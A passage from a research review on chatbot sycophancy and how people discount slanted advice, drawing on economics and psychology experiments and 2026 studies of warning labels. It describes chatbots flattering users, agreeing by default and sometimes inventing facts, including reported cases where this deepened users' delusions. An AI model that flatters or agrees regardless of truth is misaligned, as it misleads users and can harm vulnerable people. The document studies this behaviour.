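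The prosecutor has doubled the number of convictions without changing the judge's average belief, which is still 30%. She is right in 70% of cases, just as she would have been without him, so only he benefits from the investigation.

The prosecutor's success depends on how much certainty the judge requires. He can get 3/7 of innocent defendants convicted, which is the maximum under Fowlie's formula when the prior probability of guilt is 30% and the judge convicts at 50%. If she convicted only at 99%, the maximum would be 0.4%. The example shows that a listener who understands the speaker's strategy can still be steered into a decision, especially when she is already close to acting, but it gives no reason to expect that she will often become certain of falsehoods.

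### What "even ideal Bayesians" means

The paper's title says that sycophantic chatbots cause delusional spiralling "even in ideal Bayesians", and some readers took this as a very strong claim. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* summarises the finding under the heading "Even a perfectly rational person can be driven to delusion". That is literally true, but the high rates of spiralling are for the naive user, who, like the user in Batista and Griffiths's model, reasons perfectly from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

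Chandra and colleagues argue that if ideal reasoners are vulnerable, real people must be too, and that a small increase in risk matters when a chatbot has a billion users. Both points are reasonable, but we can't use their model to estimate how many real users are at risk. Its rates depend on arbitrary settings, and even its impartial chatbot would leave several million of a billion trusting users certain of a falsehood. A small risk for ideal readers also doesn't show how large the risk is for people who discount the slant badly.

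Konigsberg's replication found an even smaller risk for informed users. Fewer than 0.2% of them ended up falsely certain at any value of s, compared with 44.5% of naive users at s = 0.8. Konigsberg used 50 rounds and counted only final beliefs, which left out users who became falsely certain and then recovered. The replication also had only 800 to 1,500 runs per setting for informed users, too few to check for an excess of a few tenths of a percentage point.

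Konigsberg mainly argues that informed users protect themselves but not the people they talk to. At s = 0.8, an informed user's friend had an average belief in the truth 9.4 percentage points lower than if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot. For friends of naive users, the gap was 9.8 points. But this measure counts missing evidence as if it were misinformation. At s = 1, a chatbot that invents facts gives the same replies whether vaccines are safe or not, so by symmetry a friend who starts at 50% will also end there on average. Konigsberg still reports a gap of 9.8 points for friends of informed users in that case, all of which must come from evidence that never reached them.

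*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) objects that Chandra and colleagues give only a heuristic explanation of how users slide into delusion. It proposes a model in which the user's biases and love of flattery create two stable states, one of them delusional. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed real chat logs containing delusions. A model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs significantly better than one without the chatbot's influence on the user. This supports the feedback loop in the simulations, but the logs were chosen because they contain delusions, so they can't be used to estimate how common such loops are.

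Some people have reportedly kept believing a chatbot even after suspecting it of flattery. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. He had recognised it was flattering him, according to The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*. Allan Brooks, another user whom Chandra and colleagues cite, also came to suspect sycophancy, but his delusions still deepened.

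These men don't closely resemble the unlucky informed users in the model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyzed Brooks's logs and found agreement in 86% of exchanges and flattery in 91%, according to PPC Land. In the model, a chatbot that may invent facts would agree that often only if s were roughly 0.7 or higher, and at that level an ideal informed user soon learns to ignore the chatbot. Brooks had the suspicion, but he evidently didn't discount the chatbot's replies as that user would.

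## How well do people discount human speakers whose motives they know?

Suspecting a speaker and correctly discounting what he says are separate skills. Economists and psychologists studied the gap between them long before people could ask chatbots for advice, using sellers, stock analysts, film studios and paid advisers as the speakers. Listeners who knew of a motive usually adjusted in the right direction, but often too little. Some of the best-known evidence that they adjust too little is weaker than it looks, because its benchmark assumes purely self-interested speakers, and real speakers are more honest than that.

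### Cheap talk

Economists call a claim cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. Crawford and Sobel gave the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). The speaker knows something the listener doesn't, and the listener acts on what the speaker says. Both know that the speaker would like the listener to act somewhat differently than the facts warrant.

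Suppose a used car's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The buyer wants to estimate it accurately, and the seller wants her estimate to be 10 points too high. If she subtracted 10 from whatever number he gave, as the student did with the chatbot's inflated essay marks, he would foresee this and add 20. If she subtracted 20, he would add 30, so no fixed subtraction can work.

He can still be believed if he is vague. Suppose he says only that the car is "poor" (below 30) or "good" (above 30), and she estimates 15 or 65, the middle of each range. A seller whose car is at exactly 30 would like her to believe 40, which is 25 points from both estimates, so he has no preference between them. Sellers with worse cars prefer 15 and sellers with better cars prefer 65, so no seller gains by lying. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither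 side wants to change) has this form, in which the speaker in effect reveals only the range containing the truth. They also showed, under some further assumptions, that the best equilibrium is more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. In the car example, a seller who wanted an estimate 25 points too high could tell the buyer nothing that she should believe.

Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, tested the model in the laboratory. As the theory predicts, less information got through when the players' interests diverged more. But the senders' messages were more truthful, and the receivers relied on them more, than the theory predicts.

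Listeners who trust speakers more than a theory recommends are not necessarily gullible. If speakers tell more of the truth than the theory predicts, listeners should trust them more. The correct discount depends on how speakers actually behave, so receivers discounted correctly if their trust matched the senders' honesty.

The results in Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010), *Pinocchio's Pupil*, suggest that it didn't. In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and sent a message about it to a receiver, who then picked a number. The receiver earned most by matching the secret number, while the sender earned most if the receiver's pick was 0, 1 or 2 higher. That amount varied by round, and the receiver knew what it was. The table shows the results from Wang and colleagues' 2009 manuscript alongside the predictions of the most informative equilibrium.

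| Overstatement the sender wants | Correlation of secret number and message | Correlation of message and pick | Correlation of secret number and pick (predicted) | Receiver's points per round (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.86 (1.00) | 101.3 (110.0) |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.49 (0.65) | 86.9 (91.4) |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.32 (0) | 80.6 (80.8) |

When the sender wanted an overstatement of 2, the theory predicts that his message will carry no information and that the receiver will ignore it and always pick 3. The messages did carry some information, and the receivers used it, but they earned about what they would have earned by always picking 3. A correlation of 0.34 is enough for a well-calibrated guesser to cut her average squared error by about 12%, but the receivers got no benefit from the senders being more honest than the theory predicts.

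Some of that was ordinary sloppiness, since the receivers fell short of a perfect score even when there was no conflict of interest. But they also seem to have followed the messages too closely. Against the senders in this experiment, a receiver's best pick varied very little with the message. It was 3 after a message of 5, and 2 after any lower message.

When the conflict was small (the middle row), receivers' picks reflected less information than the theory predicts. The usual claim that people trust interested speakers more than theory predicts therefore holds here only for the large conflict.

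*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reviews 25 years of such experiments and reaches much the same conclusion. It finds that less information gets through as interests diverge, but finds little or no support for the prediction that senders give only vague ranges. Senders add something to the true number, so receivers can infer more than the theory predicts. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, also found overcommunication among Taiwanese participants, who came closer to the theory when the game had only three possible numbers.

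### Silence

A speaker who can't lie can still leave things out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places this case at the opposite extreme from cheap talk, and in theory the listener should respond to it much more harshly.

Suppose a seller has a quality rating from 1 to 5 and can either show it or say nothing. If every seller said nothing, buyers would assume an average rating of 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would do better to show theirs. Buyers would then assume that silent sellers average 2, so sellers with a 3 would show theirs too. That would lower the average among silent sellers to 1.5, which gives those with a 2 a reason to show theirs. Only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain, so a rational buyer should assume that a silent seller has a 1. Grossman and Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling.

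Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so silence was bad news, but many receivers weren't sceptical enough about it. The receivers acted in line with their stated beliefs, which suggests that they misjudged what silence meant and weren't just being careless or generous. The senders' stated beliefs about the receivers were accurate on average and influenced how much they withheld.

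The receivers trusted too much when they had no repeated feedback. When they learned after each round what the sender had hidden, they got better at interpreting silence. Such feedback is easy to arrange in a laboratory, but outside it people seldom find out what someone chose not to tell them.

Compulsory disclosure doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Complex Disclosure* (2018), Jin, Luca and Martin required senders to report their information and found that the senders had an incentive to obscure it with complicated reports.

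Film studios face the seller's choice when they decide whether to show a film to critics before it opens. In *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013) studied all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas between 2000 and 2009. Studios withheld 163 of them from critics. Critics later gave these films an average score of 30 out of 100, and none reached 67.

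If film-goers understood this, withholding a film from critics shouldn't raise its revenue. But in regressions that controlled for quality, budget, advertising and other factors, withheld films earned roughly 6% to 35% more, depending on the period and the measure. *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), an earlier analysis by the same team, put the difference at 10% to 30%. Viewers also rated withheld films about half a point lower out of ten than reviewed films of similar quality, as you would expect if more of them had hoped for a better film. In Mexico, where films usually opened after the American reviews had come out, the revenue difference was less pronounced.

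The unreviewed films ranked, on average, at about the 21st percentile of the decade's releases, going by the averages Brown and colleagues report. Studios did not withhold only their very worst films, so a film-goer who followed the theory and assumed the worst would also have been wrong, by over-correcting.

These results are only weak evidence about people who know a speaker's motive. Brown and colleagues warn that the relationship may not be causal, partly because studios choose which films to withhold from critics and never withhold good ones. In the first six years, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. They also concede that many film-goers probably don't know whether a film had advance reviews, and people who don't notice that reviews are missing can't allow for it. But studios do seem to have learned that withholding films helps, since they withheld about 6% of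 them in 2000–2005 and about 18% in 2006–2009.

### Analysts and newspapers

Stock analysts always have a motive to rate stocks favorably, and anyone can look it up. An analyst's firm earns commissions when clients trade, and any investor can act on a "buy", while a "sell" mostly concerns those who already own the stock. Companies may also deny access to analysts who rate them poorly. The pressure is greater on "affiliated" analysts, whose firms are also underwriting the company's shares. On a scale from strong buy to strong sell, only 4.5% of the recommendations examined in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2004) were negative.

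The study published in 2007 as *Are small investors naive about incentives?* compared large trades on the New York Stock Exchange, which mostly come from institutions, with small ones, which mostly come from individuals, over 1993–2002. The published version, like the earlier one, reports that large traders adjusted their response to analysts' recommendations downward.

| Recommendation | Large traders | Small traders |
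|---|---|---|
| Strong buy, unaffiliated analyst | Bought | Bought |
| Strong buy, affiliated analyst | No unusual buying | Bought |
| Buy | No unusual buying | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No unusual trading |

The large traders traded as if each recommendation were one level lower than stated, and slightly lower still if the analyst was affiliated. This discount was close to correct, because earlier research had found that the recommendations ranked stocks informatively but rated them too highly. The small traders took the recommendations literally and lost money as a result.

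Malmendier and Shanthikumar tested whether individuals just couldn't tell which analysts had a conflict. They looked at analysts whose firms never underwrite shares, who are easy to identify and had the least upward slant, and found that small traders showed no preference for their recommendations. Traders could also notice that analysts almost never said "sell" without knowing about their affiliations.

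It is harder to tell how the large traders got it right. They may have considered the analysts' motives, but affiliated analysts' recommendations also performed worse, so an institution that researched each company itself would have had reason to ignore them anyway. *When Security Analysts Talk, Who Listens?* (2007) found that large investors also appear to trade more than small ones in response to how much a recommendation or an earnings forecast has changed. So individuals may have missed the slant because they read the reports less closely in general.

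Newspaper readers are better at discounting for bias. Chiang and Knight (2011), in *Media Bias and Influence*, used surveys from the 2000 and 2004 American presidential campaigns to compare readers' voting intentions before and after their newspaper endorsed a candidate. Endorsements moved readers toward the endorsed candidate, but an endorsement of the Democrat had less influence when it came from a left-leaning paper than from a neutral or right-leaning one. The reverse held for Republicans.

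These ordinary readers applied the one-sided discount that Bayes' rule implies for a flattering chatbot. Their task was easy in some ways, because a newspaper's politics are well known, stay the same for years and can be summed up in a word. The result is also better evidence of the discount's direction than of its size. And since readers tend to share their paper's politics, there may have been fewer people left for a predictable endorsement to persuade.

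### When advisers disclose their conflicts

If people discount too little because they don't know or don't think about a speaker's motive, telling them about it should help. This is often the reasoning behind laws and professional codes that require doctors, brokers and other advisers to disclose conflicts of interest.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed how discounting can go wrong. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each estimator received suggestions from an adviser who had examined the jars more closely. The experimenters paid estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers for the estimator's accuracy too, and paid others more the higher the estimator guessed. Only some of the estimators whose advisers were paid for high guesses knew about it.

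| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Without disclosure, the conflict of interest raised the advisers' suggestions by $3.68 and the estimators' estimates by $2.60, so about 70% of the slant carried over into the estimates. With disclosure, it raised the suggestions by $7.68 and the estimates by $3.93, so about half carried over. The estimators therefore discounted the advice more when they knew the motive. But the advisers also exaggerated about twice as much, so the estimates ended up further from what they would have been with honest advice.

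Cain and colleagues offer two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Some may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, like the car seller who adds 20 when the buyer subtracts 10. Others may have felt that exaggeration was fair once the estimator had been warned. The estimators knew the direction of the slant but could not know that the disclosure had made it larger. In a follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers again found that people discounted disclosed conflicts too little, though people did better when they could compare the biased advice directly with unbiased advice.

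Disclosure can also make people more likely to follow advice that they trust less. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013), advisers recommended one of two options and stood to gain if the participant took the worse one. When the advisers disclosed this, participants trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. Refusing might have suggested that they thought the adviser was corrupt, and some felt that the adviser was now asking for a favour. The pressure eased if someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, if participants could decide in private, or if they could change their minds later.

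In a study that recorded only choices, these participants would appear not to have discounted the advice, while a survey of trust would suggest that the disclosure had worked. A researcher would need to know what the participants privately believed about the two options to interpret either result.

### What good discounters had in common

The large investors and the newspaper readers both knew which way their sources were slanted, and the slant was consistent. That can't be enough for people to discount correctly, though, because the small investors failed to do so with the same analysts, as did the estimators in the coin experiment, who knew exactly which way their advisers leaned.

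Practice doesn't guarantee improvement either. Over 45 rounds, the players in Wang and colleagues' experiment moved only slightly toward the theory's predictions, and their earnings fell a little in the rounds with a conflict of interest. Repetition also gives the speaker time to learn, as the film studios apparently did. Film-goers had seen plenty of disappointing films, but a disappointed viewer is more likely to blame the director than to remember that the film had no reviews on opening day.

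Feedback seems to help when it shows that the speaker's slant caused the error. The receivers who learned to interpret silence saw what each sender had withheld. Institutional investors can record what analysts recommended and how the shares performed, and they employ people to compare the two. The side-by-side comparison in the 2011 disclosure study gave people similar information without any experience, because the difference between the two pieces of advice showed them roughly how large the slant was.

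### How a chatbot differs from a speaker with a motive

In one respect, chatbot users have an easier task than the car buyer. The seller inflates his claims further when he expects her to discount them, and the advisers in the coin experiment did the same. A chatbot's developer has finished training it before the conversation starts. If a user privately decides to give its praise half the usual weight, the chatbot can't see that decision, and nothing in approval training makes it flatter her more to compensate. So a fixed discount, which is useless against the car seller, can work against a chatbot once the user knows the right size. (She may still change the answer if she types her suspicion into the prompt.)

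How much a speaker exaggerates depends partly on how trusting her listeners are. *Non-Fully Strategic Information Transmission* models speakers who know that some listeners may follow recommendations blindly, and finds that their messages become inflated but remain detailed. Raters who reward agreement without checking whether it is correct have a similar effect on a chatbot. How strongly it leans toward agreement then depends on how easily those raters were satisfied, and users who are harder to please get the same model.

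The direction of an AI's slant toward the user's view is also harder to learn, because it changes with the user and no simple rule covers it. Stock analysts, by contrast, lean toward "buy" no matter who is asking, so experienced investors can pass on a rule such as treating "hold" as "sell".

People may also bring habits from human conversation that don't suit chatbots. The senders in Wang and colleagues' experiment were more truthful than their interests required, and their pupils widened more when they told bigger lies, which suggests that lying took effort or made them feel guilty. People used to such speakers have good reason to place some trust even in those with a motive to mislead. A chatbot's slant has a different source, so that level of trust could be too high or too low. The social pressure Sah and colleagues found may be weaker with a chatbot, because rejecting its suggestion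 doesn't imply that anyone is greedy.

On contested topics, the largest difference between these cases and a chatbot conversation is likely to be feedback. The investor eventually sees how the shares performed, and Jin and colleagues could show their receivers the hidden information at the end of a round. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, and is told that her own view is the sensible one, may never get an answer she could use to judge how slanted the reply was.

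## Why do people correct too little in some cases and too much in others?

A lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation, because people misjudge slanted statements even when an experimenter has told them everything they need to know. They often keep believing a statement after learning that it was made on someone's orders or chosen to suit them. But they can also distrust a suspect source so much that they would have judged it more accurately without a warning.

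### Essays written to order

In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's exam answer. The essay either defended or attacked Castro. Some students learned that the writer had chosen his side, while others saw an exam question that told him which side to take. All then estimated his real attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him).

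If the writer would have taken whichever side the question required, the side he took is no evidence of what he believed. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the correct discount removes the whole effect of his side on readers' estimates of his belief. The readers removed about half of it, as did the students in a second experiment, who thought they were reading a draft speech for a college debate.

| How the writer got his side | Estimate if he defended Castro | Estimate if he attacked Castro | Gap |
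|---|---|---|---|
| Exam, chosen | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Exam, assigned | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |
| Debate, chosen | 57.7 | 22.9 | 34.8 |
| Debate, assigned | 41.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |

Psychologists call this correspondence bias, the tendency to infer that people mean what they say or do even when their situation explains it. Readers in the debate experiment had noticed that the position was assigned. Those who read an assigned defence of Castro rated the writer's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom.

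Readers may have had a good reason to infer a writer's views from an assigned essay, since it could still reveal something if only a sympathiser would know the arguments. So Jones and Harris ran a third experiment with taped speeches about racial segregation, in which listeners heard the experimenter offer the speaker a list of ready-made arguments. The side he took still strongly affected their estimates of his real views. Park (2018) re-examined the method in South Korea and concluded that its flaws may explain part of the bias, but that people also read too much into what others say.

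The readers also undervalued a statement that went against instructions. In one version of the debate experiment, the writer was told to attack Castro but produced a balanced speech. That is a fairly strong sign of sympathy, yet readers placed him at about 40, no higher than a writer who had defended Castro on orders. A chatbot user who made the same mistake would give too little weight to a hesitant "I'm not sure that's right" from a model tuned to agree, which would seldom produce it without a reason.

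The figure of one half is an average over readers who differed widely. When the exam had required the writer to defend Castro, the variance of readers' estimates was more than eight times that in any other group. Some readers took the essay nearly at face value, and others almost ignored it. In the debate experiment, readers of the assigned defence tended to fall back on their own opinion of Castro, though that pattern rests on only seven students.

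### Praise that nobody believes

Flattery can work on people who know it is empty. *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) describes an experiment in which 41 people worked on a task with a computer that praised some of them. Participants who knew the praise had nothing to do with their performance still thought better of the computer, and of their own work, than those who got neutral comments. Lee (2008) found a similar effect in a trivia game whose players knew the computer might give wrong answers, though the effect depended on how the computer presented itself and who was playing.

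These small experiments used machines that displayed stock phrases, so they are mainly of historical interest. They also measured how people felt about the computer and themselves, not whether people accepted its claims about the world.

Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), studied whether flattery still affects people after they have rejected it. As they expected, people discounted obviously insincere compliments, but "despite the correction, a positive impact of flattery may still be observed" (quoted in HKUST, 2010). HKUST describes one of their studies, in which 55 students received a blatantly flattering leaflet from an invented department store. Chan and Sengupta recorded the students' instant and more considered reactions to the store, then asked about it again three days later.

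When the students had time to think, they allowed for the store's motive, but their instant reactions stayed more favourable. According to the abstract published by the American Marketing Association, the instant attitude also had more influence on what followed. If that holds for chatbots, a user could sincerely dismiss a compliment, and appear on a trust questionnaire to have discounted it successfully, yet still become more willing to go along with the next suggestion.

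Flattery also affects recipients and onlookers quite differently. Recipients find it validating, so a user might easily spot it in a friend's conversation but miss it in her own.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments, first reported in Cheng (2025), in which people consulted a chatbot about a personal dispute. Sycophantic replies made them more certain that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, whether the dispute was hypothetical or from their own lives. The results show how strongly a chatbot's agreement can influence people, but not how well someone who suspects sycophancy can resist it.

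### Evidence that never comes to mind

A chatbot can slant an answer by leaving things out, and people misjudge such answers even when they know the exact rule for what is missing. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reports an experiment in which a computer favours evidence for whatever the participant already thinks.

The computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. A participant first saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed her all the remaining numbers on the side of 100 she had guessed. If there were fewer than three of these, it added numbers from the other side to make three.

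In one round, the participant saw 130 and guessed "above". The computer showed her 130, 150 and 70, and hid two other numbers. Under the rule, both hidden numbers had to be below 100. They would be 70 on average, so the best estimate was about 103. The average of the four visible numbers was 120, and the median participant answered 110.

A control group got the same information, but saw a 70 or a 130 in place of each hidden number. Its median answer in that round was 103. Over all eight rounds, the selection moved people about halfway from the correct answer to the plain average of the numbers they could see. It also cut their expected earnings on the estimates from €10.32 to €6.33.

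These participants had advantages that no chatbot user has. They knew that the computer selected its evidence, and they knew the rule it used and the direction of the bias. They also had to answer questions about the rule before starting, and every number they saw was real. Their main difficulty seems to have been remembering to consider the numbers they hadn't seen. When Enke added an on-screen reminder about those numbers, the error fell by about half. The error grew when he made the visible numbers harder to work with, even though the hidden ones were just as easy to infer and participants spent longer on the task.

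The average again obscures a split between participants who were usually exactly right and those who usually didn't account for the hidden numbers at all. Most participants fell into one of these two groups.

Some of Enke's participants did six practice tasks with feedback on the true average and what their estimate would have earned, but they did no better afterwards. Jin and colleagues' receivers did learn from feedback, but their feedback showed them what the sender had hidden. Enke's participants found out that they were wrong and had to work out for themselves that the missing numbers had caused the error.

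Researchers call this error selection neglect, and Little (2024) proposes it as a shared explanation for various political misperceptions. A chatbot that mentions only the studies supporting the user's side creates the same problem, and makes it harder to correct for because the user doesn't know how many studies there are.

### Other people's biases

Someone can accept that a source is slanted and still think the slant works only on other people. People readily notice biases in others but deny having the same biases themselves, a pattern called the bias blind spot. The third-person effect is the similar belief that media messages sway other people more than oneself. A user with these beliefs could agree that chatbots flatter people, and want to warn her relatives, yet see no reason to lower her own confidence in what chatbots tell her.

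One explanation is that people feel they see the world as it is, so they assume anyone who disagrees with them must be missing something. Bias is a convenient way to explain the disagreement, so people suspect it when others disagree with them but not when others agree.

A user might know that chatbots lean toward agreement and still look for bias only when one contradicts her. But with a flattering chatbot, the replies that match her opinion are the ones she should discount. The research behind this prediction is about people judging each other, so it gives a reason to look for the pattern among chatbot users rather than evidence that it exists.

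### How correction works

Psychologists once tended to assume that people who want to be accurate, and who think hard, will free themselves of bias along the way. Richard Petty and Duane Wegener developed the flexible correction model in the 1990s partly because experiments had shown otherwise. In their model, correcting for a bias is a separate job from thinking about the message. As Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, set it out, a person has to:

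1. be motivated and able to look for possible biases;
2. find one;
3. have a theory of its direction and size;
4. be motivated and able to adjust her judgement by that theory.

The model helps sort the cases of under-correction. Enke's participants knew the rule but mostly seem not to have looked for missing evidence when it mattered. Readers of the assigned essays saw the constraint but underestimated how strong it was. The students with the flattering leaflet adjusted the judgement they could control but not their first reaction. People with a bias blind spot see no need to correct at all.

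Over-correction also comes from the third step. People correct for the bias they think they have, which may be larger than the real one or may not exist at all. Chien, Wegener and colleagues (2014), in *The Flexible Correction Model*, call these beliefs naive theories of bias. In Wegener and Petty's 1995 experiments, these theories often predicted both the direction and the size of people's corrections.

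Petty and colleagues tested the idea on persuasion. They had 120 students at Ohio State University read a speech in favour of compulsory exams for final-year students. In an interview printed before the speech, the speaker had either praised Ohio State students or called them immature compared with students at the rival University of Michigan. Just before asking for opinions on the exams, the experimenters told some students not to let their feelings about the speaker influence them.

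Without that instruction, the likeable speaker was somewhat more persuasive, though the difference didn't reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. With it, the difference disappeared and reversed slightly. The instruction didn't make students any better at telling strong arguments from weak ones. They changed their conclusions without checking the speech more carefully, perhaps because the instruction came after they had read it.

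In a second experiment with 56 students, some believed that the exams would affect them personally and had few distractions. They evidently paid attention to the arguments, because the speaker's manners made almost no difference to them (9.0 for the likeable speaker and 8.4 for the rude one, on a scale from −16 to 16). But when the experimenters told such students to ignore their feelings about the speaker, they corrected for an influence that had barely existed, and the rude speaker became the more persuasive one.

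This demonstrates over-correction, but with an average of only seven students per condition. In both experiments, the instruction significantly changed opinions only among students who had read the rude speaker. Students who had read the likeable speaker moved the other way, but not significantly. A flattering chatbot is more like the likeable speaker, so these results are better evidence that people can over-correct when trying to be fair to a source they dislike than when resisting one they like.

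Petty and colleagues also had to set aside part of their second experiment because, halfway through, Michigan beat an undefeated Ohio State at football. Students who took part after the game said they had made less effort to ignore their feelings about the speaker, and the instruction had no effect on them. The researchers suggest that people may not correct for a strong dislike, perhaps because they think it is justified. Someone who believes a chatbot's developer is a political opponent might respond the same way to a request for fairness.

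### Warnings that overshoot

Researchers had seen similar reversals in studies of priming, the effect of recently used ideas on later judgements. Thinking about kindness was expected to make a stranger seem kinder, but people who noticed that something arbitrary had put the idea in their heads rated the stranger as less kind than they normally would, according to the survey by Wilson and Brekke that Econlib quotes. Econlib adds that economists might see a mix of under-correction and over-correction as a sign of rationality, presumably because the errors could cancel out. But they don't cancel out for a reader who believes too much on one topic and too little on another, since she is wrong about both.

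Some of this evidence now looks weaker. In 2018, Randy McCarthy and a large group of laboratories repeated a classic experiment in which hostile phrases made a stranger seem more hostile, and found an effect close to zero. If the original bias barely exists, it is hard to know what people in the older studies were correcting for.

Stapel, Martin and Schwarz (1998), in *The smell of bias*, reported results that would explain why some warnings cause overcorrection and others have no effect. In three studies with 333 students, those told flatly that the context was biasing their judgement and that they should correct for it did so in every condition. Those told to correct only if they felt that something might be biasing them did so when the source of bias was obvious but not when it was subtle. A firm warning would then lead readers to correct where there is no bias, while a tentative one would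 leave them influenced by subtle bias, which they most need help with.

But Diederik Stapel committed extensive research fraud. The University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012) lists 55 publications with established fraud and another 11, from 1996 onwards, with indications of it. The Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees examined *The smell of bias* and did not report evidence of fraud in it, but they did report such evidence for two of his other papers on correction, from 1999 and 2009. Stapel disputed the findings about his early work. His results on firm and tentative warnings are best treated as a hypothesis until someone else replicates them.

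### Distrusting everything

The strongest evidence that a warning can reduce people's belief in true claims comes from research on fake news. *Real Solutions for Fake News* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2021) reports a pre-registered experiment with 2,994 Americans in May 2017. Most participants rated the accuracy of nine political headlines, six false and three true. Some first saw a general warning about misleading articles, modelled on one that Facebook had used. Separately, some saw "Disputed" or "Rated false" tags under false headlines.

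The general warning reduced belief in the false headlines, but also in the true ones. The tags, especially "Rated false", reduced belief in the headlines they marked somewhat more than the general warning did, and had no measurable effect on belief in the others. All these effects were fairly modest. They didn't consistently depend on whether a headline suited the reader's politics, which is mildly encouraging for warnings on contested topics.

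The readers who lost faith in true headlines may not have made a mistake. Suppose someone learns from a warning that false headlines are more common than she had thought. If she can't tell which ones are false, then by Bayes' rule she should believe all of them less, including the true ones. She has over-corrected only if her belief falls further than the real share of false headlines justifies, and the experiment wasn't designed to measure that.

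A warning is better judged by whether it helps a reader tell true headlines from false ones. Suppose a general warning lowers her average belief in true headlines from 60% to 55% and in false ones from 35% to 30%. The gap is still 25 points, so she is more sceptical but no better at telling them apart. A tag on a false headline widens the gap because she then knows which headline to discount. *Striking the balance between fake and real* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026) examines when a warning about misinformation can leave trust in accurate information intact.

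Specific tags may also have a drawback, because readers who come to expect a tag on anything doubtful may take its absence as a sign of accuracy. Clayton and colleagues didn't find this effect in their own data, but they cite an earlier study by Pennycook and Rand that suggested it happens with untagged false headlines. A chatbot that marked some of its answers as uncertain could similarly lead users to assume the rest are accurate.

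Labeling text as AI-generated can also lead readers to discount it indiscriminately. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported that an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in headlines whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "False" label. Readers can't infer from such a label which way to correct, so they can only trust the text less.

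### When to expect each error

These findings suggest that chatbot users will correct too little when nothing in the reply reminds them of the slant. Omitted evidence is the clearest case, and users struggling with a hard question are especially unlikely to think of it. Users may also correct too little when they welcome a reply, because agreement gives them no reason to look for bias. Even when they do correct their stated opinion, the slant may still partly affect their first reaction, which is harder to change.

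People usually over-correct only when something prompts them to, such as a firm instruction to be on guard or a strong dislike of the source. They are more likely to do so when they have to guess how large the slant is. Careful readers are especially likely to over-correct when a warning comes after they have read the answer, because they may have already judged it on its merits and then discount it for an influence that never affected their judgment.

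A user can also make both errors by discounting every reply by half. If she starts at 50% with the chatbot from the fasting example, she will correct too little when it agrees, moving to 65% instead of 57.5%, and too much when it disagrees, moving to 35% instead of 20%.

She discounts every reply by 50%. The correct discount is 75% for agreement, which makes up four fifths of the replies, and zero for disagreement, so the correct average is 60%. An experimenter who measured only how much less she trusted the chatbot overall would conclude that she had it nearly right, and would miss that she discounts agreement too little and disagreement too much.

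## What happens when users are warned that a chatbot tends to agree with them?

In 2026 several research teams tested whether warning users about a chatbot reduces its influence on them. Warnings that a chatbot tends to agree with people lowered users' opinion of it but had no clear effect on its influence, while warnings that it might be trying to persuade them reduced its influence by roughly half. The difference may be smaller than these results suggest, because the main experiment on agreement warnings could easily have missed a modest effect.

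### A banner above the chat

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The conflicts were of four kinds, including leaving someone out and getting involved in someone else's business. Everyone exchanged eight messages with the same version of GPT-4o, which was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". The slant came from this instruction rather than from approval training, and it was probably stronger and more consistent than an ordinary chatbot's.

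One group saw no banner. The other three saw one above the chat for the whole conversation:

- The basic banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy banner identified the chatbot as AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
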